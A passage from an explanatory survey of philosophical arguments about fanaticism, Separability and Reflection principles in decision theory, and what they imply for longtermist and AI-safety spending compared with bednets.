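Infinity obsession counts against fanaticism to the extent that one finds it absurd. Wilkinson already accepts the infinite version of Dyson's Wager, so this objection is unlikely to persuade him. The dominance conflict is harder to dismiss, because the fanatic must give up a general principle rather than accept one more surprising verdict.

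### Separability and the bonus coin

In the argument about lives in another galaxy, the objection to timidity is that distant, unaffected lives can change the ranking of our options. Separability would rule this out, but Russell shows that Separability contradicts Stochastic Dominance, assuming that only the number of happy lives matters.

His proof, adapted from work by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, uses three prospects. For W, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. W creates two lives if that happens on the first flip, four if it happens on the second, eight if it happens on the third, and so on. X and Y also depend on a separate bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles.

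| Bonus coin | First heads on | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | flip 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | flip 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads | flip 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails | flip 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | flip 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | flip 3 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of creating three, a 1/8 chance of creating seven, and so on. W has the same chances of creating two, four, eight, and so on, so by Stochastic Dominance it is better than X. W is better than Y for the same reason.

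Suppose one prospect plays out here and another in a distant galaxy. Since W is better than X, Separability implies that W + W is better than X + W. Since W is better than Y, Separability also implies that X + W is better than X + Y. So W + W is better than X + Y. But the last two columns are identical, so the two combinations create the same number of lives whatever happens.

One could keep Separability by denying that prospects with the same chances of the same outcomes are equally good. Russell finds this untenable here, because it would then matter morally which series of coin flips determined the number of lives.

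Beckstead and Thomas object only to extreme violations of Separability, so they do not rely on the full principle. Russell answers that if the full principle is false, we should also be much less confident in our judgments about particular cases.

### Simple Separability

A restricted principle, Simple Separability, restores the galaxy argument. It covers only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, so it does not apply to W, X and Y, and it is consistent with Stochastic Dominance. Russell gives a short proof that Simple Separability and Stochastic Dominance together imply fanaticism if the number of happy lives is all that matters.

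For example, suppose an agent can either create one life for sure or take a 0.1 chance of creating 11. A distant galaxy contains no lives if the gamble would succeed. If it would fail, the galaxy contains between one and ten lives, and each number has an overall probability of 0.09.

| Total lives | Probability with the sure life | Probability with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| each number from 2 to 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
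| 11 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The gamble moves 0.01 of probability from the worst total to the best, so it stochastically dominates the sure life. Simple Separability then implies that the gamble is also better without the distant lives. The same construction works for any probability above zero. If the chance is one in a million, a prize of 1,000,001 lives is enough.

Simple Separability is also demanding. With these numbers, it rules out preferring one life for sure to a 10% chance of 11 lives, which is a cautious but hardly unreasonable preference.

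Russell leaves open whether Simple Separability is true, because he can't see what would support it without also supporting the full principle. If distant lives are irrelevant because our choice doesn't affect them, it shouldn't matter how many possible outcomes there are. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson agrees, and adds that Simple Separability would still let our decisions depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg gamble. He also thinks our uncertainty about distant events usually covers infinitely many possible values, so Simple Separability would seldom apply in practice.

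### Negative Reflection turned against fanaticism

Russell objects to the Indology argument more directly, by proving that two of its three premises, Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection, together imply that fanaticism is false.

Suppose fanaticism is true, and take two independent gambles built from the payoffs in the earlier table. The lower gamble pays 4 with probability 1/2, 20 with probability 1/4, 200 with probability 1/8, and so on. The higher gamble has the same probabilities but moves each payoff up one step in the sequence, to 20, 200, 4,000, and so on. By Stochastic Dominance, the higher gamble is better.

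If you learned that the higher gamble would pay 20, it would be worth only 20, and the lower gamble, still unplayed, would be better. The same is true for 200, 4,000 or any other payoff in the sequence. So whatever you learned, the higher gamble would not be better, and by Negative Reflection it is not better now. This contradicts the previous step, so given totalism, the three premises of the Indology argument can't all be true.

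A second, less serious problem with Negative Reflection arises for people who think some outcomes are incomparable. Suppose that neither a hike nor a theatre show is better than the other, and that adding a free sticker to the hike doesn't make it better than the show. One prospect gives the hike and a sticker on heads, and the show on tails. Another gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. By Stochastic Dominance, the prospect with the sticker is better. But it isn't better given either heads or tails, so by Negative Reflection it isn't better overall. Russell prefers to deny that outcomes are ever incomparable. He also points out that a version of the principle for "at least as good as" avoids this problem but still rules out fanaticism.

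He agrees with Wilkinson that there are good reasons to accept such principles, since we should expect judgments based on more information to be better guides. But in their general form, these principles are a reason to reject fanaticism.

### Repairing the Indology argument

As with Separability, a restricted principle supports fanaticism. Under the Sure Thing Principle, if two prospects are equally good supposing some event does not happen, they rank overall as they do supposing it happens. Repeated application extends this to questions with finitely many possible answers, but not to the infinitely many possible payoffs of a St Petersburg gamble, so the principle is consistent with fanaticism. Russell proves that it implies fanaticism about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both when combined with Background Independence, Stochastic Dominance and some further assumptions.

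An example shows why bad outcomes matter. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is −2^(−n), which rises from −1 towards 0 as n grows. This scale satisfies Background Independence, because adding m lives to every outcome multiplies every expected utility by 2^(−m) and leaves the ranking unchanged. It also avoids fanaticism about happy lives. But if miserable lives count as negative values of n, ten of them have a utility of −1,024, and there is no lower limit, so a tiny chance of enough miserable lives is worse than the certainty of a smaller number.

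Wilkinson proposes a different repair, which he calls the Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle. It applies only when you would face the same two prospects whatever the answer to some question, except that each answer adds its own fixed amount to every outcome of both. If one prospect is better given every answer, it is also better before you learn the answer. Every discovery about the Indus Valley would shift the outcomes this way. Learning the result of a St Petersburg gamble would not, since it replaces an uncertain prospect with a certain outcome. So the principle supports fanaticism without leading to Russell's contradiction. Wilkinson accepts it because he thinks which prospect is better depends on the differences between outcomes, and these stay the same when every outcome shifts by the same amount.

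This seems to give fanatics a consistent argument. It should trouble people who accept tail discounting, since they already agree that such shifts make no difference. But much of the original argument's appeal came from a broader idea, that if you know what you would conclude after learning more, you should conclude it now. A fanatic who accepts Stochastic Dominance has to reject that idea as a general rule.

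### Why Russell leaves the question open

Russell thinks the situation is unstable, because general principles count against fanaticism while restricted versions of the same principles support it. Combining totalism with expected value theory was appealing partly because it seemed to give a simple, unified account of value and risk. Once infinite gambles are included, defenders of this combination have to restrict both Separability and Reflection, and he suspects this may be a sign that something is wrong with the ideas behind these principles.

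Opponents of fanaticism can keep more of the general principles, but the ways of doing so have drawbacks. They could give each galaxy its own bounded utility scale and add the results. This keeps Separability and Reflection, but a galaxy can then become so full of value that no number of extra lives there would make up for a large loss here. They could instead put a single ceiling on the total, but then the ranking of prospects can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, even when we know exactly what happened. Tarsney's view, which relies on Stochastic Dominance alone, avoids both results by leaving many prospects unranked against each other, including extreme long shots and safe alternatives. Russell finds all of these options strange and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them.

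### An argument from rescues

Bottomley and Williamson continued the debate over fanaticism in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, published in *Ethics* in 2024. Kowalczyk argues for fanaticism about saving lives without using Separability or Reflection.

A volcano threatens two islands, and you have the only rescue boat. You are certain to reach the small island, which has one person, if you go there. The large island has four people, but you have only a 1/3 chance of reaching it. Suppose first that you don't know who is where, and that each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Going to the small island gives each of them a 3/15 chance of being rescued, and going to the large one gives each a 4/15 chance. Going to the large island is better for everyone, so it seems better overall. Since it shouldn't matter which people you save, going there should still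 be better even when you know who is where.

The argument works whenever the large island offers more rescues in expectation, so a tiny chance of saving enough people is better than saving any given number for sure. It is harder to resist by discounting small probabilities, because each person gets a higher chance of the same benefit rather than trading a likely benefit for an unlikely larger one. A critic can still discount small probabilities when judging what is best overall, but would then have to ignore a possibility that matters to every person.

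Kowalczyk also tries to solve a more serious problem, which arises when infinitely many people are in danger. Suppose they stand in a numbered row and there are two rescue plans.

| Probability | First plan saves | Second plan saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | person 1 | person 2 |
| 2/9 | persons 1 and 2 | persons 3 and 4 |
| 4/27 | persons 1 to 4 | persons 5 to 8 |

The pattern continues without end. Person 2 has a 2/3 chance under the first plan and a 1/3 chance under the second, persons 3 and 4 each have a 4/9 chance compared with 2/9, and everyone else also does better under the first plan. So the first plan should be better. But the two plans save the same number of people whatever happens, so if it doesn't matter who survives, they should be equally good. Limiting the argument to finitely many people would remove this contradiction, but we would then need to explain why the principles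 should hold only in finite cases.

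## What follows for longtermist and AI risk spending

Wilkinson does not recommend spending money on AI risk in his article, and neither do Beckstead and Thomas in theirs. Wilkinson's main example of a long shot is research into positronium computing. Beckstead and Thomas discuss the survival of our descendants only to ask how far the pursuit of infinite payoffs would change our priorities. Others have made the connection to AI while defending strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today.

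### Strong longtermism and the charge of fanaticism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that the future could hold so many people that slightly reducing the risk of catastrophe does more expected good than the best ways of helping people now. They concede that any one project is very unlikely to make the difference, which opens their argument to the charge of fanaticism. They illustrate this with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people who could have been saved will die.

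Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. Their first reply is that avoiding fanaticism may have unacceptable consequences. The 2021 text of their paper cites only Beckstead and Thomas in support, though the Global Priorities Institute's summary also cites Wilkinson. This matters because Beckstead and Thomas, unlike Wilkinson, do not conclude that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Their results show only that a critic of longtermism who rejects fanaticism must accept other counterintuitive conclusions. Greaves and MacAskill are tentative, and call research on non-fanatical theories embryonic. The latest version of their paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

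They also reply that the probabilities may not be tiny. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seatbelt. Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

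They are less sure about individuals. A $10,000 share of that spending has a chance of 1 in 10 billion. (The text gives the total as $10 billion here, but the result requires $1 billion.) The closest everyday comparison they find is wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which cuts the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear seatbelts for that reason. They trust the judgment about society and suspect that our intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable.

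### Whether AI risk work needs fanaticism

Fanaticism is a claim about every probability above zero, however small, so the case for a project with a reasonable chance of success doesn't depend on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI poses a 10% risk of human extinction and that a $1 billion programme would reduce the risk to 9.9%.

| Invented example | Whole programme | One donor's share |
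|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $1,000 |
| Chance of averting extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Expected lives saved among 8 billion people now alive | 8 million | 8 |

If every dollar does equal good, a $1,000 donation that funds a millionth of an AI safety programme has a millionth of the programme's chance of success. Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), uses an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that antimalarial bednets save a life for a little over $4,000. At that price, $1,000 saves about a quarter of a life, so the donation to AI safety would do roughly 30 times as much expected good as the same sum spent on bednets. The example leaves out future generations.

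People who reject fanaticism could accept this reasoning. For numbers up to 8 billion lives, a bounded utility scale with a far higher ceiling gives almost the same values as expected value theory. But someone who ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000 of making the difference would fund the programme and dismiss each of the million shares that make it up.

The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal, and defenders of a threshold disagree by many orders of magnitude about where to set it. Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, and Monton proposes about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Buffon's threshold rules out Greaves and MacAskill's programme, with its chance of 1 in 100,000, but not the invented one. Condorcet's rules out only the small donations, and Monton's rules out none of the three.

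Estimates of the risk also differ. In 2020 Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 in 10. In a survey published in 2018, the median AI expert put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5%, with no time limit. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the risk this century is only 0.1% and that spending $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. These figures predate most of the recent progress in AI, so they are more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than for estimating today's risk.

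The effect of spending is harder still to estimate. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is little objective guidance on such numbers, and work out a pessimistic case. If the future held 10^14 people, the risk from AI were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed 0.001% of that risk, then $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They consider these assumptions unreasonable but grant that the issue is contentious. Luisa Rodriguez has questioned high estimates of existential risk, arguing that humanity would probably recover from most catastrophes and that few threats could suddenly kill everyone.

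Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to undermine the case for mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to keep prioritising extinction risk if the chance of preventing extinction were one in a quadrillion.

### Longtermism without tiny probabilities

Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat longtermism, and returned to the question in a working paper, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023). Much depends on what people ignore. Tail discounting, which ignores a prospect's most extreme outcomes, would not dismiss even the $1,000 share. Extinction probably lies in the middle of the range of outcomes, because the future might go very well or contain enormous suffering. If so, tail discounting would still count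 any reduction in the probability of extinction, however slight.

However, tail discounting might ignore the best futures, in which people settle space or create digital minds, and this would shrink the expected number of future lives. Kosonen checks whether enough would remain for $10,000 spent on reducing extinction risk to do more good than the same amount spent on bednets, which saves about 2.5 lives. The table shows how large the future must be for this, if the population stays at 11 billion and people live for 80 years.

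| Use of $10,000 | Chance of averting catastrophe this century | Expected future lives needed | How long humanity must last, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |

The figure for AI safety uses Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of the risk. The 265-year requirement is not demanding, since a constant extinction risk of up to 0.38% a year would satisfy it. Asteroid detection, by contrast, requires humanity to survive for most of the time the Earth stays habitable.

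David Thorstad doubts that high extinction risk makes risk reduction so valuable, because high risk also shortens the expected future. Suppose every century is worth v and carries the same extinction risk r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. Surviving this century is worth v/r in expectation, so the gain is f × r × v/r = f × v, which is at most the value of one century.

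On Kosonen's population figures, a century contains about 14 billion lives. If the total risk is 1 in 6, a donation that lowers it by 1 in 10 billion removes 6 ten-billionths of that risk and is worth about eight lives. The donation still does more good than it would if spent on bednets, but not astronomically more. Longtermists can reply that we live in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall sharply, but Thorstad thinks this is probably false.

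### Ignoring the chance of making a difference

A stronger objection to the donor's share comes from what Kosonen calls state discounting, which ignores improbable states of the world rather than extreme outcomes. AI might cause a catastrophe whatever the donor does, only if she keeps her money, or not at all. Her donation makes a difference only in the state where keeping her money leads to catastrophe, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. If she ignores that state, she must treat the donation as achieving nothing, so bednets are better.

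Kosonen objects that this way of dividing the possibilities is arbitrary. One could divide them further, by how and when the catastrophe happens, until every case was improbable enough to ignore. Grouping cases by the value of their results is less arbitrary, but it can favour an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Suppose two space programmes would extend humanity's future as follows, at the same small cost.

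| Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

A threshold just above 2% excludes the chance of five billion years under both programmes. The remaining outcomes average about 1.03 billion years for the first programme and 1.04 billion for the second, so the second ranks higher, even though the first does at least as well in every row and better in one.

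A more general problem arises when many people each discount small probabilities. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and many people each control a defence system that has a tiny chance of stopping it, though together the systems would probably succeed. If firing has a small downside and everyone ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. Kosonen suggests that, to avoid this, people who discount small probabilities must consider what everyone in their position could achieve together. The chance that AI safety donors collectively avert a catastrophe may well be above the threshold for discounting, in which case no donor should ignore their own contribution to that chance.

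This requires the individual chances to be reasonably independent. If a vast number of people each pay the same stranger who claims magical powers, the chance that any of them benefits stays tiny, because all their chances depend on whether the stranger has those powers. It is also unclear whose choices count. Including people in distant galaxies makes our choices depend on what happens there, while leaving them out allows the asteroid problem to recur between planets.

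Kosonen concludes that the case for longtermism holds either way, because it is implausible to discount small probabilities without considering the group. A critic could still accept the bad result in the asteroid case as a consequence of ignoring small probabilities, much as fanatics accept the unwelcome consequences of their own view.

### Background uncertainty in practice

Tarsney supports many long shots without setting a probability threshold, because background uncertainty can make them stochastically dominant. He has in mind choices like the one between public health and reducing existential risk. Nick Bostrom estimated that the future could support 10^52 human lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting extinction risk by 1 in 10^20 would be worth 10^30 lives in expectation. Tarsney thinks it is rational, but not required, to give up a great deal of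 good for a chance that small.

The invented donation is far less extreme. Suppose $1,000 spent on bednets is certain to save a quarter of a life. With the kind of Cauchy background that Wilkinson uses for ancient Egypt, the $1,000 share of the AI programme stochastically dominates the bednets if the background has a scale of 250 million lives, which is small compared with the 8 billion people now alive. If the chance were 1 in 10^30, the scale would have to be about 10^29 lives.

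However, the background value must be independent of whether the donation works. Much of the value we are most uncertain about lies in the future that extinction would prevent, so that value can't simply count as background. The argument has to rely on our uncertainty about the past, distant parts of the universe, and whatever else extinction would leave unchanged.

### What a fanatic should fund

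Accepting fanaticism would not by itself justify spending on AI safety. In Dyson's Wager, a fanatic would fund positronium research with a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives over bednets that will certainly prevent one death. Because the payoff is infinite, a fanatic would also choose the research over an AI safety programme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone now alive, unless that programme also raised the chance of an infinite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas think that, given current cosmology, we can't rule out infinite payoffs. It is also hard to claim that our actions have no effect at all on their probability. Fanatics might then have to devote everything to raising that probability, or find that they have no idea which actions raise it.

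Beckstead and Thomas suggest one way to reduce the problem. Helping our descendants survive and flourish may be the best policy for both finite and infinite goals. It could benefit an enormous number of people, and a flourishing civilisation would be better placed to achieve infinite value, if that is possible at all. This argument would support AI safety to the extent that AI threatens our descendants, but it would equally support any other effective way of protecting them.

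Even if the suggestion is right, it would change our reasons in strange ways. The main reason to prevent climate change might be to let future people look for a source of infinite value, rather than to give many generations better lives. The main reason not to smoke might be that you could live long enough for someone to give you infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor concern by comparison.

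Pursuing infinite payoffs can also conflict with pursuing finite goods. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain, correctly, that infinite payoffs are impossible. They can spend their vast resources on an extremely good but finite utopia, or on research into infinite payoffs. If any chance of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite good, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research. They will continue even as they become more certain that it is futile, because they may never be completely certain.

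More fundamentally, the future may have no expected value at all. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, describes a model in which life spreads into clusters that the expansion of the universe isolates from one another, so no single disaster can end them all. If each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out, and life in the clusters could be good or bad on average, then huge positive and negative total values are probable enough to make the expected value undefined. Even a small chance that the model is right would make the expected value of the whole future undefined.

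In that case, expected value theory alone could not rank AI safety above bednets, or any real option above any other. Wilkinson argues that a strong enough extension of the theory could restore the rankings. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) discuss a related threat in *Longtermism in an infinite world*. If the universe contains infinite value, many of the theories that support longtermism seem to imply that none of our options is better than another.

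A ranking also would not settle how much to spend. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. They reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is right.

### Uncertainty about fanaticism itself

Someone might think fanaticism is probably false without being certain. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on a popular approach to moral uncertainty, even this person must have fanatical preferences. They use a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 about combining the preferences of different people, with moral theories taking the place of the people. The argument makes three assumptions:

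1. Every theory in which the person has some credence ranks prospects with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, each on its own scale, u₁, u₂, and so on.
2. The person also ranks these prospects by expected utility, on some scale u.
3. If all the theories agree that A is at least as good as B, the person does not prefer B. If one of them also ranks A strictly higher, the person prefers A.

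Harsanyi's theorem then implies that u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ, where every weight α is positive. If one of the theories is fanatical, its scale has no upper bound. As long as the payoffs are also good according to the other theories, u has no upper bound either, and the person's preferences are fanatical.

For example, suppose a bounded theory gives saving n lives a utility of n/(n + 100), which never reaches 1. A fanatical theory counts the lives saved, but has a weight of only one in a million. On the combined scale, a guarantee of saving 1,000 lives scores about 0.91. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^18 lives scores about 1, almost entirely because of the fanatical theory. With a smaller positive weight, the prize would have to be larger, but still finite.

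The argument works without comparing amounts of value between theories, but it requires treating moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts, which one can refuse to do. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend the rule of following whichever theory you find most credible, which violates the third assumption. Suppose you find utilitarianism most credible but have some credence in egalitarianism, and two outcomes differ only in how equal they are. Utilitarianism ranks them equally and egalitarianism ranks the more equal one higher, yet the rule leaves you indifferent. Brian Weatherson doubts that there are any interesting norms for how moral uncertainty should shape our preferences.

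Baker's *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024) considers other responses, including bounded value, risk aversion, knowledge-based decision theories, and normalisation, which puts different theories on a common scale. Normalisation alone does not avoid the argument from Harsanyi's theorem if the fanatical theory's scale remains unbounded and the theory has a fixed positive weight.

Beckstead and Thomas accept that their result may be a reason to reject expected utility theory for moral uncertainty rather than a reason to be fanatical. Infinite payoffs are also a problem for people who keep the theory, because they usually accept the dominance principles that lead from fanaticism to infinity obsession. Someone with only a slight credence in fanaticism would then have to weigh AI safety against the pursuit of infinite value, as a convinced fanatic does.
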